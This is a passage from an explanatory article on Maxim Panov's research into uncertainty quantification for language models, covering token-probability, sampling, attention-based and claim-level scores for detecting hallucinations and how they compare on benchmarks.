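# Maxim Panov on what uncertainty quantification can and cannot do for trustworthy language models

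## Who is Maxim Panov, and why does he think uncertainty scores can guard against hallucination?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false or made up. Researchers call this hallucination. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) is one way of coping with it. A program computes an uncertainty score, which measures how unsure the model is of a particular output. A higher score means the output is more likely to be wrong, so whoever runs the model can hold back high-scoring answers or mark them as doubtful. Statisticians had many such methods before chatbots arrived, but most were for models that pick a class from a fixed list or predict a single quantity. Maxim Panov is one of the researchers trying to make them work for free text.

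Panov came to the subject from mathematical statistics. In January 2016 he defended a doctoral thesis on how closely a Gaussian distribution approximates the results of a Bayesian analysis, according to the biography in MBZUAI's *Uncertainty Estimation* (2022). From 2010 he also worked part-time for DATADVANCE on pSeven, a data-analysis library that Airbus and Porsche now use. He became an assistant professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow in 2018, and in 2022 he began leading a group on AI theory and algorithms at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. He is now an assistant professor of machine learning at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, according to MBZUAI's *Maxim Panov*. He also co-leads the development of LM-Polygraph, an open-source Python library of uncertainty quantification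 methods for language models.

Panov speaks alone in three sources: the abstract of his August 2022 talk; an April 2024 interview, MBZUAI's *Separating fact from fiction with uncertainty quantification* (2024); and the slides of his keynote at the UncertaiNLP workshop on 9 November 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models* (2025). In the slides, he credits joint work with eight named colleagues "and many others". The papers and tutorials are also joint work. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tutorial, for the ACL conference in Vienna. More than 300 people attended it, according to ACL's *AAAI 2026 Tutorial "Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models"*, which announced a second edition in Singapore for January 2026. Panov is first author of the version for ECIR, an information-retrieval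 conference, in March 2026. His public statements concern reliability, meaning whether an output is right and whether a user can tell.

### From token probabilities to an uncertainty score

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. If x is the prompt and y is an answer of L tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

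P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

On one slide, Panov gives word probabilities for the sentence "He died in a plane crash in 1928": 47.0% for "died", 97.7% for "plane", 99.7% for "crash" and 36.5% for "1928". They multiply to about 17%, which is the model's probability for those words, not the chance that the sentence is true. The remaining probability includes alternatives such as "perished", which states the same fact, as well as "1930", which changes it. In a second example, a model splits its probability evenly between telling a sick person to see a "doctor" and a "physician", so each answer scores 50% even though the advice is identical.

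Panov therefore asks for a second number beside P(y | x), an uncertainty score U(x, y) that he wants "to correlate with LLM mistakes". The crudest version is the negative logarithm of P(y | x), which grows as the answer becomes less probable. Better versions try to remove variation unrelated to whether the answer is true.

That is harder than scoring a classifier. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the joint paper that introduced the library, notes that a classifier has a finite list of options, whereas the number of possible texts is infinite or grows exponentially. In his slides, Panov adds that each factor in the product takes the earlier tokens as given, whether or not they are correct. After a wrong name, the next words can get high probabilities simply because they fit it.

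The formula also doesn't cover every language model. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over repeated passes, so they have no left-to-right probabilities to multiply. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), which Panov co-wrote, therefore builds scores from other signals, such as how far the intermediate drafts differ in meaning from the final text.

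### Two sources of doubt

Panov divides uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, typically because the training data held few or no similar examples, and more data does reduce it. If a user asks when "John Smith" was born, the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, since the question could refer to thousands of people. If the user asks about a particular village doctor of the 1890s, it is mostly epistemic.

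Panov's 2022 talk already drew on this distinction, though its abstract doesn't use the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric". He complained that neural networks often make very confident predictions on data unlike their training data (roughly the epistemic case) and at the boundary between classes (roughly the aleatoric case). The distinction matters in practice because a score can detect one kind of uncertainty and miss the other. *LM-Polygraph* describes methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data. These methods are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they can fail to flag an ambiguous question on a familiar topic.

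Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is still an open problem for language models, and Panov's 2025 slides list it under emerging trends. Eyke Hüllermeier, co-author of the survey that Panov cites for the two definitions, gave a keynote at the same workshop. In his abstract, published in the proceedings of UncertaiNLP (2025), he calls the simple transfer of existing UQ approaches to language models "neither straightforward nor appropriate" and singles out the definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a problem. Using a single score U(x, y) avoids the dispute over definitions, but a user can't tell from it whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere for the answer.

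### The case for a tool added after training

Panov starts from the view that models will always make errors. "Any model that is developed will have issues," he said in the MBZUAI interview. His slides give two reasons, limited training data (the epistemic source) and ambiguous tasks (the aleatoric source). Larger datasets help with the first but not the second. *LM-Polygraph* adds that training objectives push models to respond even when their knowledge is limited, and that filters, classifiers and longer fine-tuning on human feedback can't be relied on to remove hallucinations completely.

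This part of the argument is the easiest to accept because it requires only that models sometimes make errors. The value of a remedy depends on how often they do. In April 2024, Panov called the amount of wrong information from even the best models of the time "immense", but he gave no figure.

Panov works on post-processing, which means tools that sit on top of a finished model, partly because people use very large networks and "retraining these networks is very expensive". Another reason given in the interview is that developers don't always know during training what a system will be used for. His preference predates his work on chatbots. In 2022 he was already giving special attention to methods that need only one network and no great change to its training. Post-processing also has drawbacks. Some methods need the model's token probabilities or internal states, while others need only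 its text but have to generate several answers to every question.

The last step concerns the reader, who can't tell from the text alone which statements are true, even within a single sentence. The interview opens with the New York lawyers whom a court fined over a filing that cited fictional rulings from ChatGPT. Panov said it would be a "huge improvement" in trustworthiness if a tool could pick out "a significant number" of the statements that the model is unsure about and mark them for the reader. He doesn't ask for the tool to catch every error. Marking half of the invented rulings would probably have led the lawyers to check their citations.

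But this step assumes that models are unsure and wrong at the same time often enough, a premise that gets little attention in the interview. The claim in the paper behind the interview is cautious: where the model is unsure, "there might be a high chance of a factual mistake". Panov himself complained in 2022 that networks are often confident when they shouldn't be. Readers may also trust unmarked statements more than they did before the tool existed, so the errors it misses could do more harm. The argument from cost therefore can't settle whether the scores are good enough, which has to be measured.

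### Why not simply look it up?

The obvious alternative to an uncertainty score is a fact-checker. Panov's slides compare the two on the same example, in which the prompt is "Capital of Canada?" and the answer is "Toronto". An external verifier checks the answer using a search index, a knowledge base or another language model, and returns a veracity score of 0.15, meaning the answer is probably false. An uncertainty estimator uses only the model that wrote the answer, and returns an uncertainty of 0.90.

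In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), with Panov as the last of twelve authors, argue that a model's output already contains evidence of hallucination and that uncertainty quantification can extract it. They say external sources are incomplete and storing the knowledge adds notable overhead. They scored individual claims in generated biographies, and in a human evaluation their pipeline was competitive with a tool that uses external knowledge.

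That is a good result for a method that looks nothing up, but the method is only partly independent of outside sources. Fadeeva and colleagues tested their scores against the verdicts of FactScore, an automatic system that checks claims against a knowledge source. Their pipeline also takes its cut-off for highlighting from a validation set, so somebody has to look things up at least once before deployment. And if the training data repeats a popular falsehood often enough, the model will give it a high probability every time, and only an outside source can expose it.

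Developers can use both. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2026) built the ECIR edition of their tutorial around retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. They treat the retrieved evidence as both a source of new difficulties for UQ and useful structure for it.

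### What withholding answers buys

The simplest use of an uncertainty score U(x, y) is selective generation. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the user sees the answer if its score is below τ and "I don't know" otherwise. On Panov's slide τ is 0.3, so the user would see "George Orwell" as the author of *1984* (0.12) but not "Toronto" as the capital of Canada (0.58). Panov says this threshold keeps 70% of answers and raises accuracy from 80% to 95%.

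These numbers are illustrative, not measured; the same "Toronto" answer has a score of 0.58 on this slide and 0.90 on the next. The percentages alone don't show what the user gives up, but counting the answers does. Of 100 answers, 80 are correct. The user sees 70 of them, and 95% of those are correct, which makes 66.5 right and 3.5 wrong. The 30 withheld answers therefore contain 13.5 right ones and 16.5 wrong ones. The table compares this policy with some others for the same 100 answers.

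| Policy | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 20 | 0 |
| Withhold 30 at random | 14 | 24 |
| Panov's example | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Withhold 30 with a perfect score | 0 | 10 |

So the user sees about 3.5 errors instead of 20, but nearly half of the refusals are unnecessary. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns nothing. The rule then improves the total score if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points (13.5 divided by 16.5). Errors in medicine are surely that harmful, but the interview suggests that a warning beside the answer may be enough for a casual chatbot. The trade-off also gets worse as models improve. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, withholding 30 would discard at least 29 correct ones, and the operator would want a much higher threshold.

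The example is probably optimistic too. Its uncertainty score raises accuracy by 15 points, three quarters of the 20 points a perfect score would add. Researchers measure this share of the possible gain across many thresholds with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for random withholding and 1 for a perfect ranking. In a results table later in the same slides, the best method averages a PRR of 0.446 over question answering, summarisation and translation. That is well below three quarters, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the example uses a single threshold and PRR covers many.

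### Reasoning models, agents and built-in uncertainty

When an answer is withheld, *LM-Polygraph* suggested passing the query to a person or a more advanced model. Panov's hopes for UQ also go beyond safety. He closed his 2025 keynote by saying that it might improve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and AI agents, which take actions in sequence. His list of emerging trends includes choosing the best of several chains of reasoning and stopping a chain early once the answer is certain enough.

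His own group now has some evidence for agents. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a cheap model that chose actions by default and an expensive one that decided instead whenever the cheap model's uncertainty about the next action passed a threshold. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, deferring about 15% of decisions to the expensive model could match the quality of using it throughout. With Qwen3-80B as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the expensive one, success rose from 68.3% to 80.8%, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone.

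In the control condition, handing decisions to GPT-5.2 at random brought success to 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from occasionally calling the better model, and the uncertainty score added just under four points. In MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes, the same pair of models reached 95.0% with the best uncertainty scores and 93.0% with random handoffs.

*ReDAct* reports less encouraging results for reasoning. Piatrashyn and colleagues computed average token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability at each token) on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as correct or incorrect. Its PRR was 0.424 on the chosen action and 0.168 on the written reasoning. They used only action scores in their system. This suggests that a usable signal is harder to find in long free-form reasoning, though it doesn't rule out the uses on Panov's list, which involve comparing or shortening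 chains of reasoning.

Panov wants the field to move beyond post-processing. In the 2024 interview he said that he would like to develop architectures and learning procedures that work well and have UQ "naturally embedded in them". His 2025 slides also list teaching models to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning from uncertainty-based feedback. Both would bring back the expense of training, which post-processing was meant to avoid.

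## What can be measured with and without access to the model's internals?

The ways an operator can measure uncertainty depend on how much of the model they can access. A person chatting through a website gets only text. Some programming interfaces also return the probability of each token, and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read its internal numbers too. Researchers call a method black-box if it needs only the text and white-box if it needs the probabilities or the internals. The published results, most of them from Panov's group, only partly support the expectation that white-box methods perform better because they use more information.

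### Scores from text alone

Asking the model how sure it is takes almost no extra computation, less than any other black-box method. The user can request a confidence value along with the answer or in a follow-up message, as a number or as a phrase such as "very likely". But the value is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

Another option is to ask the same question several times. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a model that spreads its probability over several answers will tend to give different ones. Write y for the answer the user would see, y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴺ⁾ for the extra samples, and s for the similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty is one minus the average similarity:

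U_cons(x, y) = 1 − (1/N) × [s(y, y⁽¹⁾) + s(y, y⁽²⁾) + … + s(y, y⁽ᴺ⁾)]

The similarity can be plain word overlap, or the verdict of a second, smaller model that judges whether one text implies the other. In his 2025 slides, Panov gives similarities for five sampled answers about the capital of France, three naming Paris and two naming Lyon. Putting two of them through the formula gives:

| Answer shown | Similarity to the five samples | U_cons |
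|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 1.00, 0.92, 0.90, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.33 |
| "The capital of France is Lyon." | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 1.00, 0.91 | 0.45 |

The wrong answer scores as more uncertain, though not by much, because the two Lyon answers support each other.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups the same samples by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The method then measures how evenly the probability is spread across the groups. The text-only version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, so groups of three and two give −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67, while five matching answers give 0. The original version weights each group by the model's token probabilities, which makes it white-box. Both versions give one score per question, so "Paris" and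 "Lyon" both get 0.67 in the text-only example, whereas U_cons gives them different scores.

All of these agreement scores rest on the assumption that stable answers are usually right. If all five sampled answers had been Lyon, the uncertainty would have been close to 0. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. It held widely, so agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness on average.

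### Token probabilities and the length problem

With token probabilities, the operator can score an answer without generating any others. The crudest score, known as sequence probability, is a sum over the tokens:

U_SP(x, y) = −log P(y | x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)]

Every token adds something to this sum, so longer answers look more doubtful just because of their length. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 1.05 and a fifty-token answer scores 5.27, even though the model was equally sure of every token. An operator who withheld high-scoring answers would mostly withhold long ones.

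The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

U_PPL(x, y) = −(1/L) × log P(y | x)

Panov calls this perplexity, although strictly perplexity is the exponential of this number, which gives the same ranking. Both answers now score 0.105. Panov says the division only "partially mitigates" the bias. Averaging can also hide an unlikely token. If a fifty-token answer has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, say a date, with 0.05, it scores 0.070. It therefore looks safer than the answer with 0.9 throughout, even though the date is probably a guess.

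Mean token entropy, the measure from *ReDAct*, instead averages the spread of probability at each token. None of the three measures separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording, as in the "doctor" and "physician" example. Sampling handles this better because a similarity model can treat the two phrasings as one answer.

### CoCoA: multiplying the two signals

Probabilities and agreement fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, did so with a family of scores called CoCoA (Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches). Panov is the last of the seven authors. They start from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing among candidate outputs. It treats the model's own distribution as the best available guide to what the right answer might be, and defines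 the risk of showing y as the average loss against answers y′ drawn from that distribution:

R(y | x) = E[r(y, y′)]

The rule picks the answer with the smallest risk, and the size of that risk then serves as the uncertainty. Different losses r lead to familiar scores:

- If the loss is 1 whenever y′ differs from y and 0 otherwise, the risk is 1 − P(y | x), which ranks answers exactly as U_SP does.
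- If the loss is 1 − s(y, y′), the risk is the average disagreement, and estimating it from samples gives U_cons.
- For CoCoA the loss is u(y | x) × (1 − s(y, y′)), where u is any probability-based score, such as −log P(y | x).

In the last case u doesn't depend on y′, so it comes out of the average:

U_CoCoA(x, y) = u(y | x) × U_cons(x, y)

Suppose the model gives the Paris sentence a probability of 50% and the Lyon sentence 20%. Then u is 0.69 for Paris and 1.61 for Lyon, and their CoCoA scores are 0.23 and 0.72. Lyon is about three times as uncertain as Paris under CoCoA, compared with 1.4 times when measured by agreement alone.

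The derivation doesn't explain why one should multiply, because it starts from a loss that already contains the product. A loss of u + (1 − s) would have led just as validly to a sum. The case for multiplying is empirical, since the sum did worse when tested. Like agreement alone, the product misses a falsehood that every sample repeats, because U_cons is then close to 0, and so is the whole score, however improbable the wording.

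The sampling takes a lot of compute, so Vashurin and colleagues also offer CoCoA Light. A small auxiliary model learns to predict the average disagreement from the network's internal representation of a single answer. Training it requires example prompts but no correctness labels. They report a negligible loss of quality, but the operator now needs access to the network's internals.

### RAUQ: reading the attention weights

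The group's other main score needs no extra samples. In a transformer, the network design behind these models, each new token draws on earlier tokens to differing degrees, called attention weights. Every layer has many parallel units, called heads, each with its own weights. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a few heads, attention to the immediately preceding token tends to drop when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait. It answered "a falcon" (the right answer is gloves and a dagger), and in one head this attention fell sharply at "falcon".

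RAUQ, short for recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification, turns this into a score. In each layer it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. The first token's confidence c is its probability. After that,

c(yᵢ) = α × P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) + (1 − α) × aᵢ × c(yᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the attention from token i to the one before it. RAUQ then averages −log c over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers. With α at 1 this is just perplexity. The authors set α to 0.2 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions.

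If a token has a probability of 0.9, its attention to the previous token is 0.6, and that token's confidence was 0.8, the new confidence is 0.56. It falls to 0.24 if the attention drops to 0.1, and to 0.28 if the attention stays at 0.6 but the previous token's confidence was only 0.2. In this formula, a drop in attention or lower confidence in the previous token reduces the result, while more attention never does. This differs a little from how Panov introduces the idea, as lowering confidence when the model attends to something uncertain.

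RAUQ is appealing because it is fast. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 1.17 seconds per answer with RAUQ and 1.16 without it, against 6.40 for semantic entropy. The errors it missed were mostly common misconceptions. For chat models trained to follow instructions, the researchers raised α to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure of its entropy, so the attention signal that motivated the method has little weight in the models most people use.

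### How good are the scores?

Panov's slides report PRR for two open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 12B. The results below come from two of his tables, which agree wherever they overlap.

| Score | Llama: questions | Llama: summaries | Llama: translation | Gemma: questions | Gemma: summaries | Gemma: translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.339 | 0.119 | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.274 |
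| Sequence probability | 0.353 | 0.173 | 0.395 | 0.382 | 0.317 | 0.479 | 0.350 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.335 | 0.336 | 0.437 | 0.447 | 0.311 | 0.576 | 0.407 |
| Perplexity | 0.392 | 0.354 | 0.402 | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.548 | 0.414 |
| RAUQ | 0.354 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| CoCoA | 0.413 | 0.283 | 0.506 | 0.464 | 0.385 | 0.626 | 0.446 |

CoCoA, the best method on average, achieves about 45% of the possible improvement, and its highest score in any column is only 0.626 out of 1. These methods are useful as filters, but they don't detect errors reliably.

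The lead over simple methods is also small. CoCoA beats perplexity by 0.032 on average but loses to it on Llama's summaries, and it has to generate several more answers to every question. RAUQ beats perplexity by 0.014, but only because of translation, since perplexity does better on questions and summaries for both models. Panov credits RAUQ with "the strongest overall performance" in a table that includes neither perplexity nor CoCoA. Vazhentsev and colleagues did include perplexity in their comparison, and RAUQ came first on questions and translation for all four main models they tested. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *CoCoA* acknowledges that earlier hybrids often failed to beat simpler baselines consistently.

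### Is more access always better?

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), again including Panov, ran the group's broadest comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. For whole answers, they used four question-answering datasets, two for translation and one for summarisation, mostly with up to 2,000 test items each. They ran the white-box tests on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and the black-box tests on the chat versions of those models as well as GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. They computed PRR for withholding up to half of the answers.

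Their results depend heavily on answer length. The degree matrix in the table below is a black-box score that averages the similarity between all pairs of samples.

| Answer length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
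| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For very short answers, the probabilities work better and take less compute. For long ones, the degree matrix, which needs only text, does much better. The size of that gap is suspicious, though, because each row of the table pools several tasks, and a method can probably raise its score just by distinguishing summaries from translations. On any single dataset with long answers, the degree matrix never scored above 0.41.

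Results within single datasets are safer, and they are mixed. With Stable LM, the degree matrix scored higher than sequence probability on TriviaQA's trivia questions (0.63 to 0.56) and on CoQA's questions about a passage (0.37 to 0.28). It scored lower on MMLU (0.35 to 0.52), a multiple-choice exam where the samples can't differ much because the only possible answers are four letters.

Asking the model to judge its own answers gave uneven results. P(True), a white-box method, uses a second prompt to ask whether the answer is true and takes its score from the probability of the word "True". On the question-answering datasets, its PRR averaged 0.03 for one small model and −0.03 for the other, no better than withholding answers at random. Earlier researchers got better results from P(True) with much larger models. Stated confidence was the best black-box method on MMLU, reaching 0.44 with GPT-4o-mini,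 while no agreement method got above 0.32. On TriviaQA, agreement did better, reaching 0.60 compared with 0.55 for stated confidence.

Some of these rankings also depend on what counts as a good answer. For Mistral's summaries in the benchmark, sequence probability scored 0.06 and semantic entropy 0.28. In the CoCoA experiments, which used the same summarisation dataset and also a Mistral model, sequence probability scored 0.287 and semantic entropy 0.008. The results probably differ because the benchmark compared each summary with a human-written one, while the CoCoA experiments compared it with the source article. This difference would also explain why agreement methods look strong in the benchmark and weak in Panov's slides. An operator who wants summaries that are faithful to the source should give more weight to the later CoCoA results.

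Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) test the effect of access more directly in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. They point out that the internal state determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution of meanings, so deeper access can't carry less information, though a method may not use the extra information. They trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from progressively deeper signals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a classifier using the meanings of 20 samples and the main answer had a ROC-AUC of 0.871 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding everything inside the network raised it to 0.910. On MMLU, the total gain from deeper access was about 0.01.

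An operator who can draw 20 samples loses only a little by lacking access to the model's internals. The internals helped most with confident errors, which agreement between samples is worst at catching. Liang and colleagues also found that established scores at every level of access used only part of the signal their classifiers could extract, so current formulas miss much of the advantage that more access offers in principle. The largest shortfall was for a stripped-down RAUQ that kept one attention head per layer.

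### Choosing a method, and the problem of closed models

Near the end of his slides, Panov offers a decision chart based on what the operator can access, whether there is enough compute for extra samples, and, for operators with full access, whether they have labeled examples of the model's errors.

| Access | With budget for extra samples | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement between samples | Stated confidence |
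| Text and token probabilities | CoCoA or another hybrid | Sequence probability or mean token entropy |
| Full access, labelled errors | Trained detector | Trained detector |
| Full access, no labelled errors | CoCoA or another hybrid | RAUQ or a similar method |

This is a sensible starting point, but it may need some amendments in light of his own group's results. In the first row, stated confidence is more than a fallback for people without a budget, since it was the best text-only choice for multiple-choice questions. In the second row, perplexity did better on average than either of the low-compute scores he names. The chart also omits answer length, which mattered a great deal in the benchmark.

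Users of closed commercial models cannot use the methods in the bottom two rows, because RAUQ and the trained detectors he names need attention weights or other internals. They can use the second row only if the interface returns token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers "often" expose only the generated text. A provider may return probabilities for one model but not another, so it helps to check the documentation for the particular model. Without probabilities, developers can still use agreement or stated confidence. Agreement is probably the better choice for free-form answers, but five extra samples mean paying for roughly six times as much generated text.

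It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest commercial models, because nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on models with up to 70 billion, and GPT-4o-mini is the only closed model in the benchmark. There is a slight sign that the ranking of methods changes as models become more capable. Averaged over three question-answering datasets, the best form of stated confidence scored 0.25 with Stable LM's chat model, compared with 0.38 for the best agreement score. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap was much smaller, at 0.40 compared with 0.42. If that trend continues, asking the model for its confidence may work better than Panov's chart implies.

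## Why score single claims, and what must a score mean to the reader?

The scores compared so far each cover a whole answer. That works for a one-line reply, but a longer text can mix true and false statements, often in the same sentence. In his 2025 slides, Panov therefore calls scores for single claims "more representative". In his example, a model asked which Nobel prizes Marie Curie won replies that she won "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 and Physics in 1903". The physics claim is right and has a confidence of 0.82. The chemistry claim has a confidence of 0.18 and is wrong, since she won that prize in 1911. Multiplying the two would give the whole sentence a confidence of about 0.15, and withholding it would remove a correct fact along with the error.

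The problem gets worse as answers get longer. When Fadeeva and colleagues had Mistral 7B write 100 biographies, each contained about 38 claims, about 11 of them false. An operator who withheld every biography with an error would have had very few left to show. The problem also affects short answers. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) put hard factual questions to four small open models in *MUCH*, a benchmark for claim-level scores. The answers averaged only about four claims, yet 60% of them contained at least one false claim. In those answers, about half the claims were still true.

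### From a text to a highlighted claim

Fadeeva and colleagues turn a text into highlighted claims in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, meaning short statements that someone could check one at a time.
2. A language model lists the words in the original text that each claim came from.
3. The program scores those words, using the probabilities the original model gave them as it wrote.
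4. It combines the word scores into one score per claim.
5. It highlights every claim whose uncertainty passes a threshold.

If a word belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, the program leaves it unmarked. In the Curie sentence, it would probably mark only "Chemistry in 1910", because the opening words belong to both claims. The reader would still have to find out whether the prize or the year was wrong.

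The first two steps are harder than they look. In the experiments, OpenAI's models handled both, and the evaluation left out about 5% of the claims from one model, Vicuna 13B, because they couldn't be matched to the original words. Dentan and colleagues object that splitting a text with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing it, and that the split can change from run to run. They instead use fixed rules that start a new claim at punctuation marks and common words such as "in" or "the". This takes 0.2% of the generation time, but the fragments often make little sense on their own.

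Agreement between samples did well on whole answers but is awkward to use for single claims. In their benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues rule it out for claims because a fresh sample may not mention the claim at all. Other researchers count how many samples imply the claim, a method that *IUQ* (2026) includes among its baselines. But with this method, if the claim is that Curie won the physics prize, a second biography that leaves out the prize counts against the claim as much as one that denies she won it.

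### How claim-conditioned probability works

Token probabilities are available for every word, but they mix several kinds of doubt. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Claim type or order:** the model may be unsure what to mention next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study.
- **Surface form:** it may be unsure how to phrase something, for instance whether to write "art" or "painting".
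- **Claim value:** it may be unsure of the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting or sculpture.

Only doubt about the value suggests a factual error. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to measure it alone. It asks how probable the chosen meaning is, given the earlier text and the type of claim the model is making. If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, the rules of conditional probability give

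CCP = P(meaning | earlier text) / P(claim type | earlier text)

To estimate the two probabilities, the program takes the ten most probable words at that position and puts each into the claim in place of the original word. A small natural language inference model, trained to judge how two texts relate, then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the word keeps the meaning, and its probability counts in both the numerator and the denominator. If it contradicts the original, the word gives a rival value for the same type of claim and counts only in the denominator. If the relation is neutral, the program assumes that the word starts a different type of claim and ignores it. So

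CCP(word) = Σ P(entailing words) / [Σ P(entailing words) + Σ P(contradicting words)]

Panov applies this to the last word of his earlier example, "He died in a plane crash in 1928", where the candidates are:

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to "1928" | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 36.5% | Entails | Numerator and denominator |
| 1930, 1929, 1933, 1931 and 1956 | 29.1% together | Contradicts | Denominator only |
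| Norway | 8.0% | Neutral | Nowhere |

CCP is therefore 36.5 / (36.5 + 29.1), or about 0.56. "Norway" would have continued the sentence with a place instead of a date, so it is not evidence against 1928. If the program had counted it as an alternative to 1928, CCP would have dropped to 0.50.

The correction is larger for "died", which had a probability of 47.0%. Its alternatives include the synonym "perished" and "also", which would begin a different claim. If the inference model classifies none of the alternatives as contradicting "died", the word's CCP is 1.

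The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of its words' CCP values, with common function words fixed at 1. If "died", "plane" and "crash" all have CCP values close to 1, the uncertainty of this claim is about 0.44, nearly all of it from the year. With raw probabilities it would be about 0.83, and much of that would come from the choice of "died" over other wordings.

The inference model's input matters more than its size. A model with 22 million parameters did as well as the default with 350 million. Fadeeva and colleagues normally give the model only the words of the claim up to the word in question. When they gave it the whole sentence up to that point, it labelled too many alternatives as entailments, and ROC-AUC on Vicuna's biographies fell from 0.66 to 0.59, which is no better than using plain probabilities.

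### What the first experiment found

The 2024 experiment covered seven models and four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Each model wrote biographies of about 100 well-known people. FactScore labelled the English claims using Wikipedia, and people labelled the claims in the other languages. ROC-AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one.

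On English text from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, CCP scored 0.66, meaning it put about two out of three such pairs in the right order. The simpler scores reached about 0.60. CCP scored only 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.56 on GPT-4 in Arabic, though the GPT-4 figure is very uncertain because people checked 200 claims and found only about 15 false. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that CCP did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token, but that probably isn't the main reason. Halving the number of alternatives lowered CCP's score by only 0.02 in a separate test, and plain sequence probability, which needs no alternatives, also did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo than on the other models tested in English.

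The best-known result is that CCP beat FactScore, by 0.78 to 0.72, when human labels were the standard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds:

- It rests on 100 claims, about 30 of them false. With so few, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.06.
- The sample seems to have been an easy one for CCP. Measured against FactScore's labels, CCP scored 0.74 on these 100 claims but 0.66 on all 3,617 from the same model.
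- FactScore gives only a yes or a no, and ROC-AUC tends to favour a graded score over a yes-or-no verdict.

So the comparison doesn't show that CCP is the better fact-checker.

### Later tests of claim-level scores

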